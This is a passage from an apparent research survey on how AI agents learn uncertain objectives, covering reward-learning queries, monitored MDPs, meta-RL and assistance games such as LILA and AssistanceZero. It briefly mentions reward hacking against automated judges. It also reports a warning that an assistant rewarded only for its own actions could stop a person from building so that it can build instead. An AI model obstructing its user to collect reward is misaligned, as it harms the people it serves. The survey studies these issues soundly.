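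PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The aim is a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets this standard, there is a state where a demonstration provides at least a certain amount of information about E. Since the program starts with finite uncertainty, it must eventually reach the standard. The proof assumes that the program knows the environment dynamics and how reliably the expert chooses, so it asks only about the reward.

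In experiments, the narrower rule helped only sometimes. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting cells, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG. A version that also weighted each state by how often the policy visits it did much better, and reached zero regret by step 50. On an 8 × 8 grid where an episode could start in any cell, the policy-focused and reward-focused rules did about equally well. Ignoring irrelevant information seems to help when much of the world is irrelevant to the task, as it is when episodes can start in only two places.

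### Asking about reward functions and test environments

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on sets of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects that the agent should approach or avoid. The program began with a million candidate reward functions, asked 20 questions, and then planned for test environments it had not seen. Questions chosen by information gain led to much lower regret than random ones, and the advantage grew over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains.

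Small questions were also useful. If Alice picks the best of five reward functions, there are five possible outcomes, but comparing them two at a time can reveal her complete ranking, which has 120. After as few as five questions, even small questions chosen at random did better than the original Inverse Reward Design, in which the designer picks from all the options at once. Large questions were better at the start.

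In these tests, a simulated person gave all the answers, using the same formula and the same reliability that the program assumed when interpreting them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method works when its assumptions about how a person answers are wrong. The method also can't learn how much a person cares about a feature that never appears in the training environment.

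*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses that gap by letting the program choose the environment. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far, and the program treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The program then proposes the environment where a revised reward function would give it the most new information. In a simplified driving task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method did better than choosing environments at random or choosing the "most difficult" ones, where cars and cones were closest.

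He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed reward functions over four rounds with each method. They counted collisions, driving off the road and five other kinds of violation in new environments, and the information-gain method led to the fewest on average. The current reward function often failed in the proposed environments, although the program did not search for failures. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because the designers had already dealt with their difficulties.

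### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A program can also invent behaviour and ask a person to judge it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. It uses a model of the world to generate four types of hypothetical behaviour:

- behaviour on which several reward networks disagree, as a sign of uncertainty;
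- behaviour to which the networks give a high reward, in case they are wrong;
- behaviour to which they give a low reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before.

The person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains the networks. It then gives the resulting reward model to an agent that plans its actions.

In a navigation task, training episodes started in the lower left corner, far from a trap in the upper right. Test episodes started in the upper right. Programs that asked only about behaviour from the training environment rarely encountered the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

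ReQueST also corrected a mistake in its reward model before the agent could exploit it. The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted that going past the goal in that direction would be even better. ReQueST asked the simulated user about positions beyond the goal, and the user labelled them neutral.

Part of this advantage came from being able to ask about any position, so Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with a program that drew random hypotheticals from the same model of the world. ReQueST needed fewer questions in the navigation task and in an image-labelling task, and its agent did significantly better in a car-racing game. But when the agents were tested in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the programs that asked about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Its questions about unfamiliar situations helped most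 when the agent would later face such situations.

### Where choosing the question helped little

In the best-known method of learning rewards from people, a person compares two short clips of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained several networks to predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation to the networks' uncertainty, and report that choosing pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks. They write that the program would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information.

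Disagreement between networks is informative only if the networks have learned something. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a program that began with 50 random comparisons scored 41.6 on a simulated running task when it chose further questions by disagreement, and 34.2 when it chose them at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial comparisons, probably because the networks were too poorly trained for their disagreements to identify useful questions. It was also smaller with 100, probably because these were enough to learn a good reward model without choosing further questions carefully.

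*LEMUR* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that learn from several teachers with conflicting preferences. Selecting the most uncertain comparisons from a pool ten times larger than necessary helped modestly, but random selection achieved most of the possible return. With a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered much more.

A program can also use disagreement among its candidate reward functions to decide whether to ask a question. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) gives each comparison a score of 0 if all the candidates agree on it and 1 if they are evenly split, and the program asks a person only when the score is above a threshold. This saves people from answering obvious questions, but the program will never ask about a mistake that all its candidates share.

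Similar rules now select training data for language models. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a program picks the prompts on which several automated judges disagree most. The paper compares training on these prompts with training on the same number of random ones. The selected prompts may also be longer or harder, so the full design adds control groups matched for such differences. The pilot includes only the random comparison, so it can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effects of these differences. The preference labels come from the average of the judges' scores, so the program gets no new evidence from people about what they want.

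### When the agent must act to see its reward

In the designs above, a person answers whenever the program asks, but in a monitored decision process the agent may have to act in its environment before it can see the reward. At each step, the environment produces a reward, and a second process, the monitor, shows the agent either its true value or nothing. The monitor can also add rewards or penalties of its own. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's return.

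Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, give the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has pushed a button, and it is penalized for pushing it. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't know this until it has seen the rewards.

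An optimistic agent never pushes the button, just as it never accepts a penalty to see the reward in active reinforcement learning. It assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the left one because it is closer. It doesn't see how much that coin is worth, so its estimate doesn't change and it takes the left coin again.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the reward estimates. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including the monitor's states and actions. It finds the least-tried combination of state and action and computes (log t)/N, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried that combination. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries the action. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. To find its way, it learns a separate function, with a signal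 of 1 for reaching its target. This signal is always visible, so the agent can learn to explore even while its actual reward is hidden.

In their tests, the large coin was worth 1 and the small one 0.1, and observing rewards usually subtracted 0.2 per step. Depending on the task, the agent had to ask directly, push a button, find the right expert among several, or perform a sequence of actions in the right order. Over 100 runs per task, only their method, out of six, found the best policy in the vast majority of runs. Its lead was not statistically significant in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward.

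However, the agent observes its rewards as a by-product of trying everything. In one task where it could ask at any step, it asked in about 7,500 of 15,000 steps, as expected if it tried asking and not asking equally often. It kept asking after it had learned the best policy. It gives up reward for information and uses what it finds, but it doesn't ask more often when its objective is less clear.

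Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, gave their agent a direct incentive to observe rewards it had never seen. The agent learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and alternates between two types of episode. In "observe" episodes, it plans to reach states and actions whose rewards it has not yet seen, with a bonus that depends on how likely it might be to see them and shrinks after each failed attempt. In "optimize" episodes, it tries to maximise its return and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. The proportion of observe episodes falls as training goes on.

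This pessimism matters when the agent can never see some rewards. In one grid, a treasure chest was worth 1 and gold bars 0.1, while some cells had a hidden penalty of 10. Even when the button revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent learned to fetch the treasure and avoid the penalty cells. The 2024 method kept visiting those cells, though Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also learn to avoid them if it started with pessimistic estimates.

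The 2025 method did better than the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the button worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the best policy in the treasure grid. This is a practical benefit of separating the agent's uncertainty about its reward from its uncertainty about how to observe it. However, the researchers tuned the bonus sizes by hand for each environment.

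### Who does the asking

These systems ask about the reward because their designers programmed them to. In most of them, a separate program rather than the trained policy chooses the questions during training, and the policy learns from the resulting reward model. ReQueST's racing agent, for example, can steer, accelerate and brake, but has no way to ask whether it should leave the road. Its success is evidence that answers to well-chosen questions can improve a policy, but not that a policy would learn to ask them.

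Monitored decision processes come closer, because looking at the reward is one of the agent's actions. Agents that explored in more standard ways seldom looked when looking carried a penalty, and they often settled for the small coin. Even the successful agents had no reason to keep looking once they had learned the task, because the coins were worth the same in every episode. Looking would remain part of the best policy only if the reward changed between episodes in a way the agent couldn't detect without looking.

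## Agents trained across many reward functions

Meta-reinforcement learning can make an agent uncertain about its reward function. For each task, the designers draw a new reward function and don't tell the agent which one. The agent makes several attempts at the task, remembers earlier attempts during later ones, and learns to maximise its total return. If testing which reward function applies raises that total, training should favour policies that test, even though nobody programs the agent to ask or test.

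Suppose a household robot serves several dinners for one owner and then moves on to the next. Plain plates earn 0.6 per dinner from every owner. Blue plates earn 1 from half of the owners and nothing from the rest. A robot that serves each owner once should use plain plates, because blue ones earn only 0.5 on average. Over five dinners, plain plates earn 3.0. A robot that tries blue first and then keeps whichever is better earns 0.5 on average at the first dinner and 0.8 at each later one, or 3.7 in total. It gives up 0.1 on average at the first dinner to find out which reward function applies, and gains 0.2 on average at each later dinner.

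Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the training objective. In slightly simplified notation, it is

J = E[ G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + … + G_H ],

where H is the number of attempts at each task and G_i is the return of attempt i. The first K attempts are free, meaning that their returns don't count. If K is 0, as it is for the robot, a test can lower the total. If K is 1 or more, the agent can test for nothing, so its tests don't show that it would give up reward for the answer.

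The agent also has to see its reward while it acts. Beck and colleagues treat the task's identity as a hidden part of the environment's state, and they include the latest reward in the agent's observations because the agent needs information about the unknown reward function.

### Acting on a belief about the task

An agent could base every decision on its whole history. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show that the best policy needs only the current state and a belief about the task. If w is a candidate task, the belief in w after several steps is

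b(w) ∝ p(w) · p₀(x₀ | w) · ∏ P(r_t, x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t, w).

Here p(w) is the probability that the designers draw task w, and p₀ is the probability of the starting state x₀ in that task. Each remaining factor is the probability of the reward and next state that the agent observed after taking action a_t in state x_t. The belief can therefore cover both the objective and the environment dynamics. If the starting states and dynamics are the same in every task, only the rewards change the belief.

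In one of their tasks, the agent must find a target somewhere on a semicircle, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the target. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target is equally likely to be at any of ten points and that the agent can pass five of them per attempt. The best search then goes like this:

1. The agent starts with a belief of 0.1 in each point.
2. It passes the first point and gets no reward. Its belief in that point falls to 0, and its belief in each of the other nine rises to 0.11.
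3. By the end of the first attempt it has passed five points without a reward, so it gives each of the other five a probability of 0.2.
4. In the second attempt it goes straight to the unsearched half. It gets a reward at the seventh point, and its belief in that point rises to 1.
5. It stays there, and in every later attempt it goes directly to the seventh point.

This agent finds the target in 1.5 attempts on average. An agent that uses Thompson sampling needs 5.5, because it goes to one randomly drawn point per attempt. Humplik and colleagues found the same contrast in trained agents. Their agent searched as much of the semicircle as it could in each attempt and skipped the parts it had already covered. An agent trained with PEARL, an earlier method based on Thompson sampling, went to a single spot each time.

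The semicircle doesn't show whether an agent would sacrifice reward for information, because there is no reward to give up until the agent finds the target. A bandit task in the same paper, with 20 arms and 100 rounds, requires that sacrifice, because each time the agent tries an unfamiliar arm, it uses up a round it could have spent on the best arm so far.

### Why exploration is hard to learn

Even if testing is part of the best policy, training may not find that policy. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a very small problem. In the first episode, where rewards don't count, the agent chooses one of several actions, only one of which reveals which task it is in. In the next episode, a single action gives a reward of 1, and which one depends on the task.

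The agent should choose the revealing action first. But early in training it doesn't know how to use the information, so it earns no more after the revealing action than after any other. Training therefore doesn't favor that action, and because the agent rarely takes it, the agent gets little practice using what it reveals. Suppose there are eight actions and the agent acts at random 10% of the time. If it currently prefers one of the other actions, it takes the revealing one about once in 80 episodes, and from those episodes it must learn a separate response for each task.

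Liu and colleagues found what they call a chicken-and-egg problem in a 3D task where the agent has to learn its objective from a sign. The sign is behind a barrier and names one of three colours (blue, red or green). The agent knows whether to fetch a key or a block, but only the sign shows which colour is correct. The right object gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that guesses among three equally likely colours loses a third of a point on average, so until it can use the sign, it does best to touch nothing. But while it touches nothing, reading the sign can't raise its return. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that learn exploration from the later return, and all three got stuck this way, with returns close to 0.

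*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested RL², an agent that has a memory and learns only from its return. RL² did well when a simulated point had to find a hidden goal, but it failed in more complex tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that, in a simple task, an agent can learn to search for the rewarded goal without a bonus for searching.

### Rewarding exploration separately

For harder tasks, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for information about the task. They train two programs to predict the next reward r and state s′. One knows which task it is, while the other has only the agent's history. The bonus for a step is

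log P(r, s′ | task, s, a) − log P(r, s′ | history, a).

The bonus is large when knowing the task would have made the outcome easier to predict, since the outcome is then evidence about the task. The bonus is almost zero for pure noise because neither program can predict it. On a patch of random sensor readings in one test, the informed program's prediction error averaged 1.312, but the bonus averaged −0.006.

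Zhang and colleagues trained agents on six sets of simulated movement tasks. Four sets varied the reward by changing the goal's location or the rewarded speed, and two varied the dynamics. Their agent did substantially better than earlier methods. In a walking task, it tried the possible speeds in its first attempt and settled on the rewarded speed in its second. When they removed the bonus for gaining information about the task, performance dropped sharply. However, this bonus rewards all information about the task, including facts that don't affect what the agent should do.

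Liu and colleagues propose DREAM, a method that first identifies which facts matter for a task. DREAM turns each training task's label into a code. One policy learns to perform the task using the code, while a penalty removes any information from the code that this policy doesn't need. A second policy learns to explore. Its reward for each step is the information that the step adds about the code, minus a small penalty for taking time. It can therefore learn even while the first policy is still performing badly. After training, the agent no longer has the label, so it infers the code from what it saw while exploring.

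DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign. Liu and colleagues also proved that in a general version of their small problem, DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. In their other tests, the agent knows its goal and only has to learn facts about the world, such as where buses go or which ingredients are in which fridge. Without the penalty on unneeded information, DREAM wasted its exploration on grey buses that never helped it reach a goal.

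Humplik and colleagues use labels more directly. They train a separate network to predict the task from the agent's history, and the policy acts on that network's internal representation of the belief about the task. The designers have a label for every training task because they sampled the tasks themselves. Agents trained this way generally did better than agents with only a memory, including in the bandit task. In four harder tasks, where the agent had to find a rewarded speed or location, agents that learned to predict a description of the task did better than all the agents without labels.

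The hardest test was a grid of nine tiles, where a rolling robot had to discover which of 704 possible sequences earned a reward. The probability it gave to the true sequence rose quickly each time it found another tile in it. Even after training on about 600 sequences, it did worse on new ones than on those it had trained on.

In all three methods, the designers tell some part of the system which task it is in during training. This is easy if they generated the reward functions with a program, and harder if the objective is what a particular person wants. The task label doesn't have to describe the objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that a recommendation system could use usernames as labels. But the system would still need a reward for each person during training, and the agent would learn about that reward.

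### Testing what pays with a magic wand

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, by Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), describes agents that run something close to an experiment on their reward. The agent moves around a room with four objects and earns a reward for touching the odd one out. Only one feature (colour, shape or texture) counts in each episode, and the agent can't see which.

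An episode has four trials. In the first three, no object is unique, but the agent has a "magic wand" that can change one feature of one object per trial. If all the objects are red, for example, it can turn one blue and touch it. A reward then shows that colour is the feature that counts. In the last trial, the wand no longer works, and three of the four objects are each unique in a different feature. The right choice earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 in the earlier trials.

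In the harder episodes, two objects share each feature at the start. If two objects are red and two are blue, the agent has to turn one of the red ones blue and then touch the other red one, which is now unique.

Agents that learned from rewards alone were right 24.0% of the time in the easy version and 24.6% in the hard one, close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four objects at random. Agents that also learned from explanations were right 96.9% and 90.5% of the time.

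A program generated the explanations during training. Some described the object next to the agent, and others explained a reward, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agents learned to predict these sentences but never received them as input, so they didn't need them after training. In the hard version, agents that predicted only object descriptions learned nothing. Those that predicted only reward explanations made some progress, but agents needed both kinds to master the task in the time available. Explanations that fitted the room but not what the agent had just done didn't help.

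The reward explanations name the hidden feature, so they are task labels written as sentences. The agents learned to experiment, but only when the designers repeatedly told them during training what their experiments should have shown.

These experiments concern the reward, since the wand works the same way in every episode, and the results determine what a successful agent does in the last trial. But they don't show that an agent would give up reward to learn its objective. In the early trials, the agent can earn a reward only by making an object unique and touching it. An agent that cared only about the current trial would also try a new feature after each failure and reach the last trial knowing which feature counts. A penalty for using the wand would make the test stricter.

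Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout training and gave the agent no wand. The rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so three objectives fitted the reward equally well. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. When the training explanations mentioned only one feature, agents chose the object unique in that feature 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture. The designers' explanations resolved the ambiguity. Training otherwise gave the agents no reason to distinguish the three objectives and no way to test them.

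### Learning to experiment by imitation

An agent may not have to discover how to experiment on its own. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate the recorded actions of an expert that first experimented and then used the results.

The main tests used five variables, A to E, whose influences on one another differed between episodes. The agent has five steps to change variables and observe the effects, then receives a cue naming the variable to maximise. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended most strongly on D or on variables that acted through D, yet the agents still came close to the best possible reward. Their choices also matched the expert's more closely than simple rules did, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest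 value.

Agents that could only watch the variables did much worse than those that could change them. The agents generalised well after training on 1,277 causal structures, less well after 428, and poorly after 195. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones, and the agents learned to experiment on exactly those, including in combinations that the recordings didn't contain.

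The agent gets its objective from the cue, so all the information it gathers is about the world. The same paper returns to the wand task, where what earns a reward is hidden. The expert tries colour, shape and texture in turn until one earns a reward, then sticks with it. Agents that imitated it could handle new combinations of features, and could also cope when all three features started out in pairs, although at most two had done so in the recordings. Predicting explanations again helped them considerably.

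Lampinen and colleagues then described the wand task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever led to reward, and tested it on a case where the third did. The model could identify and use the new feature if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably with both.

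The model may have copied some of this behaviour. In these examples the expert always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, even after it had found the answer, and a model can repeat a fixed routine without being unsure of anything. When the researchers changed the expert so that it stopped testing after a success, and held out texture, the examples never showed a test of texture, and the model did much worse on it. Copying is a weaker explanation for the model's correct use of a result it had never seen, a reward for the third feature. But the reward was always unknown at the start, so these tests don't show whether the model or the agents would experiment less if they already knew what was rewarded.

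### Rewards unlike those in training

Beck and colleagues note that meta-learning fits the agent to its training tasks, which may make it worse at others. Grigsby and colleagues tested how well such agents handle new kinds of reward. In one task, the agent had to reach a hidden goal while wind pushed it in an unknown direction. During training, goals appeared only in three quarters of the area. When the researchers put them in the remaining quarter, an agent trained by ordinary meta-reinforcement learning did far worse than a hybrid they call MetaBFM.

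In another task, a simulated walker trained in 10,000 versions of its body and surroundings, always with the same reward for walking. The researchers then rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. The ordinary agent could see these rewards but didn't adjust to them, much like the agent in Shah and colleagues' work that kept collecting negative rewards it could see. The walker's reward function had never changed during training, so there had been nothing to find out about it.

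MetaBFM adds zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises many possible objectives without needing designers to specify a reward for each one. The method approximates any reward function as

r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z,

where φ(s) is a learned list of features of state s, and z gives each feature a weight. When the agent meets a new reward, the program estimates z from the rewards it has seen so far, and the agent follows the policy it has practised for that z. In the wind task, MetaBFM kept improving for more than 20 attempts, although it had trained with only three per task. The walker also improved on all three new objectives. On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM did about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones. It did learn to reach new hidden targets in all 50 environments.

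MetaBFM can also explore before it tries to earn reward. In a grid where few cells gave reward, exploring first improved its estimates of the reward and its later returns. But the designers decide when it explores, through a setting they can change between attempts. The exploration bonus depends on how new a state is and how badly the agent predicted the dynamics, so the agent doesn't seek out states where candidate reward functions differ. It finds evidence about its reward largely as a by-product of exploring, as Parisi and colleagues' agents did when they tried everything.

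### What the agent identifies

In most of these experiments, the agent's evidence about its objective is the reward, which it may not be able to see after deployment. The coloured sign is an exception because the agent could read it without receiving any reward, although it had learned what the sign meant from rewards in training.

The reward in these experiments also matched exactly what the designers wanted. The results therefore can't show whether an agent would look for the intended objective or the implemented reward if the two differed, and its training gives it evidence only about the reward. Suppose a household robot were trained with many plate counters, each counting plates of a different colour. It would learn to put down one plate of each colour and watch the counter, and could soon work out which colour to serve. If the owner wanted the table bare, the robot could read the counter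 perfectly and still not find out, because every reward function it had learned to consider involved putting plates on the table.

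## Agents trained beside a partner who knows the goal

Several research groups have built training set-ups in which a partner knows the objective, as a homeowner would, and the agent sees no reward while it acts. The agent has to learn the objective from what the partner does.

Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman gave an early demonstration of this kind of training in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. Their method, LILA, jointly trains two neural networks, a principal that stands in for a person and is given the task, and an assistant that isn't. In most of the experiments, they move about a 5 × 5 grid that holds ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal's input specifies which kind to collect. Each object of the target kind gives the pair a reward of 1, and each object of the other kind gives −1. An episode lasts ten steps, and the target can change between episodes.

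The agents can't send messages. At each step they can only move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The assistant can't learn the target by trial and error either. An object disappears when an agent reaches it, whether or not it was the right kind, and only the training algorithm receives the reward. The reward includes no bonus for watching the principal or guessing the target correctly.

### What each set-up produced

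Woodward and colleagues ran four experiments, the first in two versions. They report the average reward per episode and how much of it each agent contributed.

| Experiment | Set-up | What the assistant does | Joint reward | From the principal | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Both agents see the whole grid | Watches the principal, then helps | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1B | As 1A, but each move by the principal subtracts 0.4 | Works out the target early and does most of the collecting | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
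| 2 | Each agent sees only one cell around it, and objects lie along the edge | Follows the principal until a move reveals the target | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | One object; the principal's moves subtract 0.1; the assistant knows the target half the time | Moves into the principal's view and waits for a response | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Agents see images, and a person plays the principal | Watches the person, then helps | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

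In experiment 1A, a principal trained to work alone earned 4.0, and a pair whose assistant could also see the target earned 4.9. An assistant that couldn't see the target made up most of that difference by watching the principal. It needed memory to do this. An assistant without memory moved about 80% of the time but never collected an object.

The only change from experiment 1A to 1B was a penalty that gave the principal a reason to move only as much as needed to show the target. The assistant did nearly all of the task, and in some episodes it learned the target from the principal staying still. A principal working alone under the same penalty earned only 1.2.

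In experiment 2, the assistant had to stay near the principal to see what it did. The assistant followed the principal until the principal did something that made sense for only one of the two targets, then went to collect objects itself. It acted to learn the objective and used what it learned, but it gave up very little reward by following. If both kinds of object are equally likely to be the target, an object picked at a guess is worth nothing on average, so an assistant that doesn't know the target has nothing better to do than follow.

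Experiment 3 comes closest to a real question. The principal can't tell whether the assistant already knows the target, and any step it takes to inform the assistant lowers their shared reward. The agents settled on a routine:

1. An assistant that doesn't know the target moves to where the principal can see it.
2. The principal moves until it can see the object.
3. If the assistant should collect the object, the principal takes one more step towards it. Otherwise it stays where it is.

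The assistant received an average reward of 0.5, which is what an assistant that always knew what to do would receive if the object is of the target kind in half of the tasks. Without the principal's help, it could expect only 0.25, since it would know the target in only half of the episodes. The answers reduced the joint reward by about 0.1, which is less than the information in them added.

Woodward and colleagues attribute the routine to the principal's uncertainty about what the assistant knows. This is plausible, because a principal has less reason to volunteer information that its partner may already have. But experiment 3 also had a different grid and only one object, so it doesn't isolate that cause. The experiment had only eight possible tasks, and the agents trained on all of them. The paper describes the routine only for assistants that don't know the target. To rule out a habit,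 one would want to know how often assistants that do know the target approach the principal.

### Ten people and a wrong fruit

For experiment 4, Woodward and colleagues recruited ten people who didn't know the research and paired each with a different trained assistant. Each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 without, collecting either lemons or plums. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, a significant improvement. Pairs of trained agents scored 4.6.

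In 12% of the games with people, the assistant picked the wrong fruit and kept collecting it. In the remaining games the average was 4.7, about the same as for two trained agents. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated with people as well as with their training partners, but sometimes misread what people wanted. The comparison slightly favors the assistants, because it excludes failures only from the games with people. When agents were trained from images, 64% of training runs failed even with the more stable of two algorithms.

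### Predicting a house from the first few blocks

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants for a game with more than 10^400 possible objectives, whereas LILA's assistants had to distinguish only two. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block gives a reward of 1 if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 if it moves the building further away. An assistant that is right with probability p therefore earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should usually build only where it is more than 50% sure.

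This makes the game hard to learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Early in training, the assistant can't yet predict the house and mostly places wrong blocks, so with PPO it learned to build almost nothing. Agents in Liu and colleagues' sign task similarly learned to touch nothing.

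AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rules and the reward, but here the reward depends on the hidden blueprint and the next state depends on the person. The network therefore makes two extra predictions from the history so far: which type of block the blueprint has at each position, and what the person will do next. To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures:

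1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't simulated before. The network estimates how much reward would follow from there, and the program uses this to update its estimates for the earlier actions.

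For the reward in step 3, the program averages over the possible blueprints:

R̂(h, a^H, a^R) = Σ_θ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) · p̂(θ | h′).

Here h is the history before the two actions, h′ is the history after them, a^H and a^R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and p̂(θ | h′) is the predicted probability of blueprint θ. The designers have the true blueprint for every training house and train the network to predict it. These blueprints serve as task labels, much like those that Humplik and colleagues used.

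Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses with a program that imitates human builders. Alone, this program completed 70.8% of the house on average, using 200 placing and breaking actions. With AssistanceZero, it completed 79.8% using 158 actions, and the assistant built 27.0% of the house. The best PPO assistant built 7.2%, even with a reward that counted only its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could lead an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can build instead.

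Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models, using a more realistic simulated builder that needed 245 actions when working alone. One assistant learned to predict what builders do next, and the other also learned to imitate a human expert helping. These two assistants saved the builder about five actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

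Sixteen people then built the same house under four conditions, in random order, after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper, who couldn't see the blueprint either. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

### Watching or finding out

AssistanceZero's search could, in principle, favour an action because of what it would reveal. The network predicts the blueprint again after each simulated human action, so if an action is likely to make the person show more of the blueprint, the search can include that benefit when it values the action. But the assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it has no way to ask the person about the blueprint.

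The behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues describe is mostly inference from what the person does anyway. The assistant watches the person outline a foundation and then digs it out. It infers the shape of a roof from the first part and completes it. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. Building too high could equally be a test of the person's reaction or a wrong guess that the person corrected, and the paper has no experiment that distinguishes the two. An experiment could compare how often the assistant builds in places it is unsure about when the person can correct it and when she can't. AssistanceZero is good evidence that training can produce agents that infer a complicated objective and act on it, but weak evidence that they act in order to learn it.

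An assistant that only watches also has to decide when it has seen enough. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem for a helper in a grid world, which has less left to help with if it waits but may help with the wrong goal and have to change course if it commits early. Asking a question could shorten the wait. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chat assistants trained in assistance games would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes both such questions and the user's effort in answering them in an assistance game.

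### Rewarded questions about where things are

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, trained an agent that does household tasks in a simulated home, such as taking a knife to the sink, and can ask questions in words. One network chooses the questions, and another carries out the task using the answers, which come from a program with access to the true state of the home. The first network is first trained to imitate questions that people chose, and then trained by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward of 1 for a completed task, and loses 0.01 per step, 0.05 per question and 0.1 for a question the program can't answer.

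In rooms the agent hadn't seen before, it completed 18.3% of tasks without questions and 33.6% when it could ask, with an average of 0.71 questions per task. Asking a few well-chosen questions worked at least as well as getting the answers to every relevant question at the start, more than three per task, which led to 32.0% completion. When Gao and colleagues made the program ignore half of the questions about location, the agent adjusted by asking fewer of them and more about direction. When they cut the penalty per question to 0.002, lowered the penalty for invalid questions and let the agent ask after every step, it asked 21 questions per task, but its success rate rose only to 34.7%.

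These results show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask a question when the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking. But 65% of the questions were about where an object was, and another 21% were about which way to turn. The agent already had an instruction saying what to do, and mostly needed help finding its way around. The remaining 14% asked what an object looked like. The answer can help the agent recognise an object or tell it which of two knives the user means, and only the second use concerns the objective. The agent is rewarded in the same way whether an answer clarifies the objective or helps carry it out. It therefore learns to ask for the information it most often needs to complete the task, which in DialFRED was usually an object's location.

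### Conventions that fail with a new partner

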